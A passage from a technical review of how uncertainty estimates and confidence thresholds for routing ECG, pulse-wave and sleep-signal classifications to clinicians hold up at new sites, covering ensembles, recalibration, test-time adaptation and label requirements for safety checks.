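| Packed ensemble | 0.07 million | 34 microseconds |

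Dropout uses a single network, which has about 0.25 million weights here, so the figure of one million seems to come from counting those weights four times. All these running times are negligible if the recording goes to a hospital server. They matter more on a battery-powered patch, where Ibrahim and colleagues found dropout and ensembles demanding to run.

Adding more members to an ensemble may not be worth the extra computation. When Rahman and colleagues increased batch and packed ensembles from 4 to 32 members, sensitivity, specificity and F1 changed by less than 0.003. But they tested this only on patients from the source collection, and members that share weights may make more of the same errors on unfamiliar traces.

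### Evidence and distance in a single run

An evidential network tries to express both kinds of doubt in one run. It gives each of $K$ labels an amount of evidence $e_k$, which is zero or more, and converts these amounts into probabilities and an overall uncertainty $u$:

$$S = \sum_{j=1}^{K}(e_j + 1) \qquad p_k = \frac{e_k + 1}{S} \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

With two labels and no evidence for either, both probabilities are 0.5 and $u$ is 1. With 98 units of evidence for each label, the probabilities are still 0.5, but $u$ is 0.01. The first result suggests an unfamiliar trace and the second an ambiguous one. A router can send on any recording with a high $u$ or a low $p_k$.

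The weakness is that the evidence comes from a network that learned only from the training recordings. If a slipping electrode produces a spike shaped like a ventricular beat, the network may give 98 units of evidence to "ventricular" and none to the other label. The probability is then 0.99 and $u$ is 0.02, so the router accepts the wrong label.

Rahman and colleagues describe one such network for detecting heart attacks, which its developers argued was faster and lighter than earlier methods. But the ECG benchmarks, pulse-wave studies and sleep studies do not include evidential networks, so there is no evidence here that a threshold on $u$ transfers better than one on plain confidence.

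Distance-based methods leave the classifier as it is and compare its internal features for a new trace, $h(x)$, with those of the training recordings. The Mahalanobis distance is a common choice:

$$D^2(x) = \min_k \,\bigl(h(x)-\mu_k\bigr)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(h(x)-\mu_k\bigr)$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the average of the features for label $k$, and $\Sigma$ describes how the features vary around those averages. The method needs one run of the network and a small calculation. Deep SVDD, the filter that Ibrahim and colleagues tested on a wearable patch, also rejects recordings by distance.

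A threshold on distance can be very sensitive to a new recorder. Suppose there is one label and 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. At the source site, $D^2$ averages 100, and about 5% of recordings exceed 124. If a new recorder shifts every feature by half a standard deviation, the average rises to 125, and about half of all recordings exceed the same threshold. The review queue would be ten times as long, even though the shift may not have changed any labels.

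### Nine diagnoses at three sites

The most useful ECG comparison for routing is *Evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods in multi-label classification*, by Barandas, Famiglini and colleagues (2024). They trained networks to recognise nine findings in twelve-lead ECGs from a Chinese competition dataset of 6,871 recordings, keeping a tenth for testing. They then applied the networks unchanged to 4,301 recordings from the US state of Georgia and to the German dataset PTB-XL. After preparation, every recording was ten seconds long and had a sampling rate of 250 Hz.

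The bootstrap ensemble trains each member on a different random sample of the recordings. The Laplace approximation starts from one trained network, estimates how much its weights could vary while still fitting the training data, and draws members from that range. All methods with several members used 15. The table shows the ECE.

| Method | Chinese test set | Georgia | PTB-XL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
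| Single network | 0.047 | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| Dropout | 0.057 | 0.043 | 0.040 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.048 | 0.120 | 0.115 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.026 | 0.034 | 0.045 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.045 | 0.048 | 0.062 |

Averaging over separate networks or dropout runs kept the scores much better calibrated at the two new sites. This is encouraging for a router that uses the averaged probability. But each Chinese recording has only about one of the nine findings, so "absent" answers dominate the ECE there.

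The deep ensemble was better calibrated than the single network, but its F1 in Georgia was only slightly higher, at 0.736 compared with 0.715. Both had scored well above 0.8 at the source site.

On PTB-XL the ensemble's F1 was lower still, at 0.559, partly because "normal" is labelled differently there than in the Chinese collection. The standardised version of PTB-XL merges "normal ECG" with "sinus rhythm", which only means that the heartbeat starts in the usual place. The Chinese collection uses the label for normal ECGs only. An abnormal ECG with sinus rhythm therefore counts as normal in PTB-XL but not in the Chinese collection. When Barandas and colleagues kept only the PTB-XL recordings whose labels matched the Chinese usage, the F1 rose to 0.699. (The calibration figures above are for this subset.) Uncertainty estimates cannot detect such a difference, because it does not affect the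 traces.

Barandas and colleagues also measured how well each score ranked wrong answers below right ones. On the Chinese test set, the largest probability did best for every method. At the new sites, scores based on disagreement between members generally did better, and ensembles ranked answers most reliably. Every kind of score ranked answers less well at the new sites than at the source site.

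They measured uncertainty by adding the entropies of the nine findings, so a recording with one very uncertain finding can have a lower total than a recording with slight uncertainty in all nine. If all nine have a confidence of 0.95, the total is 2.6 bits. If one has a confidence of 0.5 and the other eight have 0.99, the total is only 1.6 bits. A router with a limit of 2 bits would accept the second recording and send the first to a clinician. The total also depends on the number of findings, so the limit would have to change whenever the developer added one.

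Units can cause a similar mistake. Barandas and colleagues used base-2 logarithms, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 instead of the 0.69 it has with natural logarithms. Zhang and colleagues used natural logarithms, and their limit of 0.4 would be 0.58 on the base-2 scale.

### A threshold on disagreement across three sites

Barandas and colleagues also applied a fixed threshold at the new sites, which few studies do. They routed recordings by the variance of the probabilities from the deep ensemble's members, a measure of disagreement similar to mutual information. They set the threshold to send on 15% of the training recordings.

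| | Chinese test set | Georgia | PTB-XL subset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recordings sent on | 20.7% | 38.5% | 31.7% |
| Wrong answers that the router sent on | 57.6% | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| F1, all recordings | 0.856 | 0.736 | 0.699 |
| F1, accepted recordings | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.795 |
| Accepted-case error | about 11% | about 19% | about 26% |

The last row is calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers that Barandas and colleagues report, where a recording apparently counts as wrong if any of its nine labels is wrong. Routing helped at every site, because the accepted recordings had a higher F1 than the full set. But the same threshold worked less well in Georgia, where the router sent on nearly twice as many recordings as on the Chinese test set and the error among accepted recordings also nearly doubled. Sadib and colleagues saw the same two failures with thyroid images.

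The routing rate had already risen from 15% to 20.7% without a change of site. Ensemble members tend to agree more on recordings they trained on, so a developer who sets the threshold on training data will underestimate the number of reviews. Setting the threshold on held-out recordings from the source site would have avoided this part of the increase.

Barandas and colleagues did not report the same figures for the single network, so their experiment does not directly show whether plain confidence would have done worse. They did vary the threshold for both variance and the largest probability, and counted how often the router made the right choice, either accepting a right answer or sending on a wrong one. At the best threshold, this share was above 80% on the Chinese test set and about 70% at the new sites. Even with a perfectly reset threshold, the router would therefore have been less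 accurate at the new sites than at the source site.

The calibration results suggest that a threshold on a deep ensemble's averaged probability is the most likely to transfer. Dropout looks almost as promising on calibration and requires less training. The evidence for both is indirect, because neither method has reported figures for accepted-case error and routing rate at a frozen probability threshold.

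### Eleven methods for atrial fibrillation

Rahman and colleagues tested eleven methods on a simpler task, deciding whether a ten-second Holter segment shows atrial fibrillation. They trained one set of networks on the Long-Term AF Database, which has day-long recordings from 84 patients, and tested them on other patients from the same database. For the external test, they used the MIT-BIH Atrial Fibrillation Database, which has recordings from 23 patients, and correctly resampled it from 250 Hz to 128 Hz. The table shows the plain network and five of the methods.

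| Method | Specificity, same database | Specificity, external | Sensitivity, external | AUC, external |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain network | 0.941 | 0.752 | 0.893 | 0.911 |
| Dropout | 0.978 | 0.602 | 0.887 | 0.862 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.978 | 0.604 | 0.895 | 0.873 |
| Batch ensemble | 0.988 | 0.632 | 0.872 | 0.881 |
| Packed ensemble | 0.994 | 0.581 | 0.953 | 0.944 |
| Laplace, last layer only | 0.946 | 0.756 | 0.895 | 0.903 |

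Rahman and colleagues recommend batch and packed ensembles, which did best on the source database and needed little computation. The external results support this recommendation much less. The packed ensemble had the highest AUC but the lowest specificity, so it still ranked segments well but its operating point no longer suited the data, much as happened with ECG-JEPA on the handheld recorder. It raised about 17,600 false alarms on the 42,041 segments without atrial fibrillation, compared with about 10,400 for the plain network. It labelled 72% of all external segments correctly, compared with 81% for the plain network.

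These differences may depend on a few patients. The source test set was a tenth of the 84 patients, or about eight people, and the results don't include a range over repeated training runs. The methods performed more similarly on a larger Belgian collection, where training and test patients came from the same clinic, with a specificity of 0.932 for the plain network, 0.936 for the deep ensemble and 0.942 for the packed ensemble.

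The benchmark tested routing only on the source database. As the confidence threshold rose from 0.55 to 0.95, packed and batch ensembles rejected the fewest segments. Rejecting few segments is an advantage when nearly all answers are right, as they were on that database. It would be dangerous on the external database, where 28% of the packed ensemble's answers were wrong. Rahman and colleagues did not report how many segments any method would have rejected there, so their recommendation does not cover whether a threshold set on one database works on another.

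Their calibration figures also conflict with the text, so the sensitivities and specificities are safer to rely on. They describe the plain network as strongly overconfident on the source database, with an ECE of 0.230, but it labelled 93.4% of the segments correctly. Since confidence cannot exceed 1, overconfidence could account for at most 0.066 of this ECE. The rest must come from confidence that was too low or from an error in the calculation. In the external table, one method has an ECE of 0.010, but they name a different method, with 0.081, as the best calibrated.

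### When an unfamiliar trace gets the right label

Out-of-distribution detection means finding inputs that differ from the training data. Barandas and colleagues tested it with PTB-XL recordings that showed only diagnoses outside their nine labels, either heart attacks or enlarged and thickened heart chambers. The table shows the AUC for telling these apart from the Chinese test recordings.

| Score | Heart attack | Enlarged or thickened chambers |
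| --- | --- | --- |
| Single network, largest probability | 0.758 | 0.702 |
| Single network, Mahalanobis distance | 0.614 | 0.569 |
| Dropout, predictive entropy | 0.767 | 0.717 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 0.450 | 0.529 |
| Deep ensemble, predictive entropy | 0.794 | 0.764 |
| Deep ensemble, mutual information | 0.751 | 0.787 |

Using fifteen networks improved on plain confidence by 0.04 for heart attacks and by up to 0.09 for the other group. The Mahalanobis distance did worse than plain confidence, although it was designed for this purpose. Mutual information from dropout was no better than guessing, probably because the dropout runs all start from the same learned weights and make the same mistakes.

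The recordings with unfamiliar diagnoses also came from a different country and different recorders than the Chinese recordings, so these AUCs partly measure the change of collection. The fixed threshold on variance gives a fairer comparison within PTB-XL. With it, the router sent on 63% of the recordings with heart attacks and 67% of those with enlarged or thickened chambers, but only 32% of recordings with known labels, so the unfamiliar diagnoses evidently did raise the ensemble's variance. Even so, the router accepted about 810 of the 2,214 heart-attack recordings, for which the classifier had no correct label.

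An unfamiliar recording can be easy to classify. A handheld recorder may filter the signal in a way that moves its features far from the training data but leaves the irregular rhythm of atrial fibrillation obvious. If the classifier labels 950 of 1,000 such recordings correctly, a router that sends every unfamiliar recording to a clinician creates 1,000 reviews to catch 50 errors.

Monachino, Zanchi and colleagues took a network that had learned general ECG patterns from about 295,000 people, kept it fixed, and trained only a final layer to detect atrial fibrillation in handheld recordings from CinC 2017 (supplement to the preprint *Beyond full fine-tuning*).

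| Network | CinC 2017 (source) | MIT-BIH Atrial Fibrillation Database | Georgia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained from scratch | 0.899 | 0.820 | 0.787 |
| General network, all layers retrained | 0.953 | 0.950 | 0.863 |
| General network, final layer trained | 0.964 | 0.990 | 0.932 |

The third network had a higher AUC on Holter recordings from Boston than on the handheld recordings it was trained for. The handheld collection includes noisy traces and other irregular rhythms, which may make it harder to classify. A detector that flagged the Boston recordings as unfamiliar would have been correct, but there was little reason to route most of them elsewhere.

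These results suggest that better features can do more for a new site than a better estimate of uncertainty, because they correct some errors rather than sending them for review. The gain was especially large for individual patients in the Boston database, where the AUC per patient averaged 0.84 (standard deviation 0.16) with the network trained from scratch and 0.99 (0.01) with the third network. But AUC does not depend on the threshold, so a router built on the general network would still need its own test. The results are not directly comparable with the external test by Rahman and colleagues on the same database, because that test counted atrial flutter, a related rhythm, as atrial fibrillation, while Monachino and colleagues counted it as a negative.

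Distance may be more useful as a warning about a whole site than as a score for one recording. For each finding, Barandas and colleagues measured how far the distribution of features in the training data would have to move to match the distribution in each test set. Performance dropped more for findings with larger distances, with a correlation of −0.92. This calculation used the test labels, which a new clinic would not have at first.

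### Two thresholds for unknown diagnoses

*SafeECGMatch* (Koh and Jang, 2026) deals more explicitly with unfamiliar diagnoses. It addresses training on a few labelled ECGs and many unlabelled ones, some with diagnoses that the labelled set lacks. An ordinary method would assign known labels to the ECGs with unfamiliar diagnoses and then train on those wrong labels.

Their system gives each recording two sets of scores. The classifier produces softmax shares $p_k$ over the known labels. A separate detector asks, for each label in turn, whether the recording really belongs to it, and produces a probability $q_k$. The detector's answers do not have to add up to one, so it can reject every label. The system keeps a recording only if it passes two thresholds:

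$$\sum_k p_k q_k > T_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_k p_k > T_2$$

Suppose the classifier gives shares of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the detector gives 0.10, 0.30 and 0.20. Plain confidence is 0.90, which many routers would accept. Multiplying each share by the matching detector value and adding the results gives only 0.09 + 0.024 + 0.004 = 0.118, so the system leaves the recording out. The system does this calculation separately for the ordinary trace and for its frequency spectrum. It uses validation data to adjust the confidence of both the classifier and the detector.

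Koh and Jang report better accuracy and calibration than earlier methods on PTB-XL and a PhysioNet competition dataset. They use the thresholds to select training data, but a router could apply the same rule, and would then have two thresholds to transfer to a new site. The classifier and detector share the layers that extract features from the trace. If a new recorder makes an unknown disease look like a known one in those features, both can be wrong at once, and the second threshold gives no protection.

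### The same methods on pulse waves and sleep

Studies of other signals can show whether the advantage of ensembles is specific to the ECG. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2026) compared eight techniques on two pulse-wave tasks, detecting atrial fibrillation and estimating blood pressure. No technique was best throughout, and the ranking changed with the form of the uncertainty score and the measure used to judge it. Bench and colleagues recommend checking reliability within small groups of predictions as well as over the whole test set, because doctors often act on only a few measurements from each patient.

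A sleep study gives stronger support to ensembles, although its subjects were mice and rats. In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of network, U-Sleep and CNN-GRU, to label four-second windows of electrical recordings as wakefulness or one of two sleep stages. They tested nine methods on five new groups of animals, which differed in genes, laboratory or species, and often in equipment and labelling.

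The table shows averages over the new groups. Each ensemble had ten members. MultiSWA is an ensemble in which each member is an average of weights from successive points in training. The last column shows the error among accepted windows, averaged over all possible acceptance rates, so lower is better.

| Method | F1 | Brier score | AUC for unfamiliar recordings | Average accepted-case error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
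| U-Sleep, single network | 0.760 | 0.242 | 0.72 | 0.054 |
| U-Sleep, deep ensemble | 0.821 | 0.162 | 0.81 | 0.027 |
| CNN-GRU, single network | 0.771 | 0.215 | 0.75 | 0.055 |
| CNN-GRU, deep ensemble | 0.797 | 0.187 | 0.81 | 0.036 |
| CNN-GRU, MultiSWA | 0.777 | 0.209 | 0.85 | 0.055 |

The deep ensemble halved the average error on accepted cases for U-Sleep and cut it by a third for CNN-GRU. The gains were much smaller on animals like those in the training data, where no method raised the F1 by more than 2.2 percentage points. A Laplace approximation of the last layer did not change the results. In ECG studies, Barandas and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues also found that it performed almost identically to a single network on outside data. It takes little compute, but there is little reason to expect its threshold to transfer any better than one set on plain confidence.

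With CNN-GRU, MultiSWA was the best of the nine methods at recognising recordings from unfamiliar animals, but it was no better than a single network at keeping wrong labels out of the accepted set. A developer who chose a routing score by its success at out-of-distribution detection would therefore have picked MultiSWA without improving on the single network's routing.

The single U-Sleep network was also slightly more confident on windows with artefacts than on clean ones, with an AUC of 0.44 for detecting artefacts. The deep ensemble raised the AUC only to 0.51, which is close to chance, so a router would still need a separate quality check.

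The average over all acceptance rates does not show how well any one threshold works, and the calibration results are a reason to be cautious about keeping a threshold fixed. Sørensen and colleagues found that averaging often reduced overconfidence in the new groups, but the effect varied between groups and some methods became underconfident. A router with a fixed threshold could therefore accept too many errors in one laboratory and send too many recordings for review in another.

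## Recalibrating and resetting the threshold at a new site

A clinic whose threshold no longer works can correct the classifier's scores, set a new threshold or change the classifier itself. The most dependable corrections need recordings from the new site that a cardiologist has labelled. Other corrections need only unlabelled recordings, but they leave the clinic unsure how many accepted answers are wrong.

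### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling divides all of a network's raw outputs by one constant, $T$, before applying softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 lowers all confidences, and a $T$ below 1 raises them. The developer picks the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled local recordings.

With two labels, confidence depends only on the gap $d$ between the two raw outputs. A larger gap means higher confidence whatever $T$ is, so scaling never changes the order of the recordings. A router with threshold $\tau$ accepts a recording when

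$$d \ge T \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

With a threshold of 0.95 and $T = 2$, the gap must be at least 5.9, which corresponds to a score of 0.997 before scaling. The clinic would accept the same recordings if it left the scores alone and raised the threshold to 0.997. With two labels, temperature scaling therefore has the same effect on routing as changing the threshold, but it also gives staff more accurate probabilities.

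With three or more labels, the order can change:

| Recording | Raw outputs | Confidence, $T = 1$ | Confidence, $T = 2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2, 1, −6 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| B | 1.8, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

Recording B has higher confidence than recording A before temperature scaling but lower confidence afterwards, because raising the temperature increases the probability of two competing labels for B and only one for A.

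Temperature scaling also cannot move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. In the earlier example of a network with eleven missing leads, the raw output for atrial fibrillation was 1.5 for a healthy person and 2.25 for a patient. Both stay positive after division by any $T$, so the network still reports atrial fibrillation in both. Platt scaling adds an offset $b$, which can be applied to the raw output like this:

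$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(wz+b)}}$$

With $w = 1$ and $b = -1.875$, the two scores become 0.41 and 0.59, and a cut-off of 0.5 separates them. The prevalence correction uses the same formula with $w = 1$ and an offset calculated from the two prevalences.

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy does not fall as confidence rises. Suppose a classifier is tested on four groups of 100 local recordings, in order of increasing confidence, and labels 70, 86, 80 and 96 correctly. The second and third groups are out of order, so the method merges them and assigns confidences of 0.70, 0.83, 0.83 and 0.96. Isotonic regression can correct distortions that a single temperature cannot, but recordings in the merged groups have the same score, so a threshold can't separate them.

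Isotonic regression also needs more labels near the threshold. If the classifier happens to be right on all 30 of the local recordings with the highest confidence, isotonic regression gives them a confidence of 1.00, which passes any threshold, even though the true error rate for such recordings could still be almost 10%.

### Recalibrating only the accepted cases

A single temperature has to fit easy and hard recordings alike, although a router only needs accurate scores for those it accepts. Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration*, propose training two components together. A selector gives each case an acceptance value $a_i$ between 0 and 1, and a recalibrator gives it a corrected confidence $q_i$. With $c_i = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, they minimise

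$$-\frac{\sum_i a_i\left[c_i \ln q_i + (1-c_i)\ln(1-q_i)\right]}{\sum_i a_i}$$

plus a penalty if the average acceptance value differs from the share the user wants to accept. Rejected cases have little weight, so the recalibrator can concentrate on the rest. Zollo and colleagues prove that in a simple two-group population, where one temperature cannot suit both groups, joint training can reach perfect calibration but neither component can do so alone.

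The tests of the method used images. RxRx1 contains microscope images of cells from different experimental batches, and CIFAR-100-C contains distorted photographs. The table shows averages over acceptance rates from 50% to 100%, except in the first row, where the system accepts everything.

| Method | ECE, RxRx1 | Accuracy, RxRx1 | ECE, CIFAR-100-C | Accuracy, CIFAR-100-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
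| Temperature scaling, accept everything | 0.055 | 0.274 | 0.041 | 0.438 |
| Temperature scaling, reject the least confident | 0.071 | 0.353 | 0.048 | 0.553 |
| Selective recalibration, trained jointly | 0.039 | 0.218 | 0.026 | 0.500 |

Selective recalibration had the lowest calibration error of the three on both collections, but on RxRx1 the answers it accepted were less accurate than the full set. It selects cases whose confidence matches their accuracy, so it may keep answers that score 0.70 and are right 70% of the time, and reject answers that score 0.70 but are nearly always right. That suits a doctor who wants trustworthy probabilities, but a clinic that wants few accepted errors would have done better here by rejecting the least confident cases.

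### How many labels a safety check needs

Suppose a clinic wants to show that fewer than 2% of its accepted answers are wrong. If the true error rate were 2%, a random sample of $n$ accepted recordings would contain no errors with probability $0.98^n$. This probability first falls below 5% at $n = 149$, so a random sample of 149 accepted recordings with no errors is enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 2%.

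| Errors found in the sample | Accepted recordings needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 149 |
| 1 | 236 |
| 2 | 313 |
| 12 | about 970 |

The clinic has to fix the sample size beforehand, because if it keeps adding recordings until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. A router with a true error rate of 1% would pass the smallest test, 149 recordings with no errors allowed, only 22% of the time. With about 970 recordings and up to 12 errors allowed, it would pass about 80% of the time.

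Reviewers' routine labels do not count towards this total because they come from recordings that the router did not accept. Someone also has to label a random sample of accepted recordings, preferably one per patient, because the classifier's errors tend to cluster within patients.

Rare diagnoses take much more labelling to check. If reports of ventricular tachycardia make up 1% of accepted answers, a random sample of 149 contains one or two of them. The clinic can pick out 149 of these reports to check because it knows what the classifier reported, but the cases the classifier missed are hidden among the other answers. To show that the router accepts a wrong answer for fewer than 2% of people with the condition, the clinic needs 149 people who have it. If they make up 1% of patients, that means labelling about 14,900 recordings. At three minutes each, this takes 745 hours, compared with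 about seven and a half hours for 149 recordings.

### Recalibrating before the move

A developer without local labels can still try to make the scores more robust in advance. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 networks on eight image tasks, four of them medical. They fitted temperature scaling, isotonic regression and several newer methods to images from the source domain, then measured calibration on images from other scanners, populations or places.

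The choice of method mattered less than the data used to fit it. Adding unrelated photographs of textures to the source images improved calibration at the new sites. About one texture for every ten source images worked well, even for mammograms and retinal photographs. Once the researchers accounted for these extra images, they found no significant difference between the methods.

The textures probably work by lowering confidence in general. A network may confidently label a picture of bark or cloth even though no label fits, and the recalibrator raises the temperature to compensate. This helps at a site where the network is overconfident, but can make it underconfident at the source. Roschewitz and colleagues found that better calibration on shifted images often came with worse calibration on source images. In a two-label router, a higher temperature has the same effect as a stricter threshold,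 so the extra safety would require the clinic to do more reviews.

For ensembles, however, the extra images often made calibration worse, and recalibrating each member before averaging gave the best results on shifted images. All of this evidence comes from images, so an ECG developer who wanted to use the texture method would need to find a suitable set of unrelated signals and test the method on ECGs.

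### Sending on a fixed share of recordings

A developer who knows what has changed may not need labels, as with the lead-I thresholds that Coppola and colleagues set for RELAY and ECG-JEPA on hospital recordings. A percentile threshold can be set with less knowledge of the change. The clinic collects unlabelled recordings from its own patients, sorts them by confidence and sends on a fixed share, such as the least confident fifth.

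This controls the workload to within a margin that depends on how many recordings the clinic uses. For $n$ independent recordings, Zollo and colleagues give the margin as

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted risk of being outside it. With 1,000 recordings and a 5% risk, the true routing rate is within 4.3 percentage points of the intended one. With 10,000, it is within 1.4 points.

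If a new recorder only rescales the scores of a two-label classifier, a percentile threshold fully corrects for the change. The recordings keep the same order by confidence, so the router sends on the same fifth of them as before.

The result is very different if every recording becomes harder to classify. In this invented example, the scores are calibrated at both sites.

| Recordings | Confidence at the source | Confidence at the new site |
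| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 easy | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 400 medium | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 200 hard | 0.70 | 0.60 |

At the source, a threshold of 0.95 accepts 800 recordings, of which 16 are wrong, and sends on 200. The two policies then give these results at the new site:

| Policy at the new site | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Accepted-case error | Sent for review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the threshold of 0.95 | 400 | 12 | 3% | 600 |
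| Send on the lowest fifth | 800 | 48 | 6% | 200 |

The percentile threshold keeps the number of reviews at 200, but the error among accepted cases triples. The classifier's scores had correctly fallen, but the threshold fell with them, so no additional recordings were sent for review. At a site with easier recordings, the same policy would send people recordings that did not need review.

Li and colleagues propose a percentile threshold for DeepArrhythmia but leave it to future work. Their results suggest that the percentage would be difficult to choose, because a share taken from one dataset would have been wrong for another. In both sets of routing figures they report, the router sent nearly three times as large a share of segments for extra measurements on MIT-BIH as on VitalDB. Micro-F1 on INCART was highest when the system sent on almost everything, but on VitalDB it peaked at 0.926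 with the most lenient threshold tested and fell to 0.912 when the system sent on everything.

A percentile threshold also depends entirely on the confidence ranking, which can be less reliable at a new site. Kamel and Nadeem found that rejecting a fixed share of restored ECGs helped less on PTB-XL than on MIT-BIH. In the retinal study by Srivastava and colleagues, referring more of the Indian photographs lowered the AUC on the rest.

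### Adapting the network without labels

Test-time adaptation uses unlabelled recordings from the new site to change the network itself while it is in use. According to *RECAST* (2026), a paper on adaptation for body signals, some methods update the network's normalisation layers, which keep internal signals on a standard scale. Many minimise entropy, which means they adjust the network to make its predictions more confident.

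Adapting a model by entropy minimisation is risky for a router because it may raise the confidence of a wrong answer, say from 0.90 to 0.96, without any new evidence about the patient. The answer then passes a threshold of 0.95 that would previously have stopped it.

BeatRhythm-TTA is a method designed for ECGs. Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation for ECG Classification via SQI-Gated Self-Training and Beat-Rhythm Consistency*, describe how it adapts to a recording:

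1. It finds the heartbeats and gives each a quality score, based on how concentrated and steep the QRS complex is and how much the baseline drifts.
2. A slowly changing copy of the network, the teacher, classifies the trace. The method uses the teacher's answer only if the average quality is at least 0.05 and the probability of every label is at most 0.3 or at least 0.7.
3. The main network learns to give the teacher's answer for a distorted copy of the trace.
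4. It also learns to produce similar internal features for the original and the copy, both for the whole trace and for each heartbeat.

Adaptation changes only the scale and offset settings of the normalisation layers. Jiang and colleagues trained a network on PTB-XL to predict six labels and tested it on recordings from China and Georgia. Without adaptation, its F1 averaged 60.59% across the labels and the two collections.

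| How the network adapts | Worst other method | Best other method | BeatRhythm-TTA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the whole collection at once | 49.50% | 60.64% | 62.42% |
| One recording at a time, keeping the changes | 54.92% | 60.62% | 61.74% |
| One recording at a time, starting afresh each time | 45.95% | 60.66% | 62.63% |

BeatRhythm-TTA raised F1 by one to two percentage points. The other methods barely helped at best, and some made performance much worse, so a clinic would have been better off leaving the network unchanged than choosing a general-purpose adaptation method at random.

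Jiang and colleagues report that the F1 on the whole collection fell from 62.42% to 61.89% without the quality check. But if the software follows their formula exactly, every detected heartbeat scores at least about 0.07, so the limit of 0.05 never excludes a trace in which the method finds heartbeats. The gain from the check may therefore have little to do with rejecting noisy traces, and could instead come from the weight the method gives to cleaner heartbeats.

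Their results also show how adaptation can invalidate a threshold. AdaBN, which recalculates the normalisation layers for the new data, lowered the average AUC on the whole collection by 2.8 points but the F1 by 11.1 points. The scores therefore probably shifted relative to the cut-off for a positive answer, while their ranking stayed mostly intact. BeatRhythm-TTA may also shift scores, but in a helpful direction. When it was reset for each recording, the AUC rose by only 0.3 points but the F1 by 2.0 points.

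Jiang and colleagues measured only AUC and F1, so it is unclear how many errors would pass a routing threshold after adaptation. Adaptation also changes the network that the threshold was set for. The changes either build up over time or, if the network is reset each time, differ slightly for each patient's recording. The simplest way to keep the threshold meaningful is to adapt once, freeze the network and then check the threshold on labelled local recordings, but this gives up part of the advantage of adapting without labels.

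### Fine-tuning on a few hundred local recordings

ADAPTOOD, a method from Vavaroutas and colleagues, retrains part of a network on labelled local ECGs. The "uncertainty" in its description is a distance between two whole datasets, so a router can't use it to score individual patients.

The method first combines two measures of the difference between source and target signals into one number, $D$. It then decides how many of the network's $L$ layers to retrain, starting from the output:

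$$L_{\text{retrained}} = \frac{L}{2}\left[(1-D) + e^{-\alpha D}\right]$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly the number of retrained layers falls as $D$ rises. With ten layers and $\alpha = 1$, ADAPTOOD retrains nine layers for a mild shift ($D = 0.1$) and about five for a severe one ($D = 0.6$). Vavaroutas and colleagues say that less familiar data get more extensive retraining, but under this formula they get less. ADAPTOOD also adds small trainable matrices to the layers, which reduces the number of weights to store, and searches automatically for good training settings.

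They took a network trained to detect atrial fibrillation in CinC 2017 recordings and adapted it to new tasks, mostly telling healthy from unhealthy ECGs.

| Collection | Labelled ECGs for retraining | Accuracy, best other method | Accuracy, ADAPTOOD | Sensitivity, ADAPTOOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIT-BIH heartbeats | 1,000 | 0.940 | 0.953 | 0.820 |
| PTB diagnostic ECGs | 1,000 | 0.875 | 0.922 | 0.948 |
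| Adults or newborns | 100 | 0.882 | 0.942 | 0.980 |
| Twelve-lead CODE-test | Part of 827 | 0.894 | 0.922 | 0.641 |

The method of Vavaroutas and colleagues beats the best alternative by 1.3 to 6.0 percentage points. The improvements they highlight, 7% in accuracy and 12.9% in precision, come from comparisons with weaker methods. They also claim better calibration but report no measure of it.

Retraining replaces the final layers, so the old threshold no longer applies. To set a new one, the clinic needs a second set of labelled recordings, because a network is usually too confident on the recordings it was trained on. If the clinic has only 100 recordings left for the safety check and finds no errors in them, it can show that the error rate is below 3%, but not below 2%.

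The second set should also come from different patients. Li and colleagues trained a conventional network on MIT-BIH that found 90.0% of supraventricular beats when the training and test sets could share patients, but only 9.7% when the patients were different.

### What monitoring can detect without labels

After any of these changes, the clinic can monitor the routing rate, the distribution of confidence and how often the classifier reports each diagnosis, all without labels. If the router normally sends on 20% of recordings, chance alone moves the rate by up to about 2.5 percentage points in a batch of 1,000. A rise to 30% therefore means something has changed, but it doesn't show whether the recordings are harder or only the confidence scores are lower.

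A percentile threshold keeps the routing rate constant, so the clinic has to watch the threshold value instead. In the example above, the lowest confidence the router accepted fell from 0.97 to 0.91. If the network adapts to new recordings, a rise in confidence may simply result from the adaptation.

From these figures, staff would notice within a day that ECG-JEPA reported atrial fibrillation in practically everyone on the handheld recordings that Coppola and colleagues tested. But HuBERT-ECG reported it in about 4% of recordings, which looks plausible even though the true share was 13%. Without labels, a clinic cannot tell whether the model is missing cases or atrial fibrillation is uncommon among its patients.

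Monitoring also cannot detect a change in labelling practice, or an artefact that the classifier confidently mistakes for a disease, unless the artefact happens often enough to change the number of reports.

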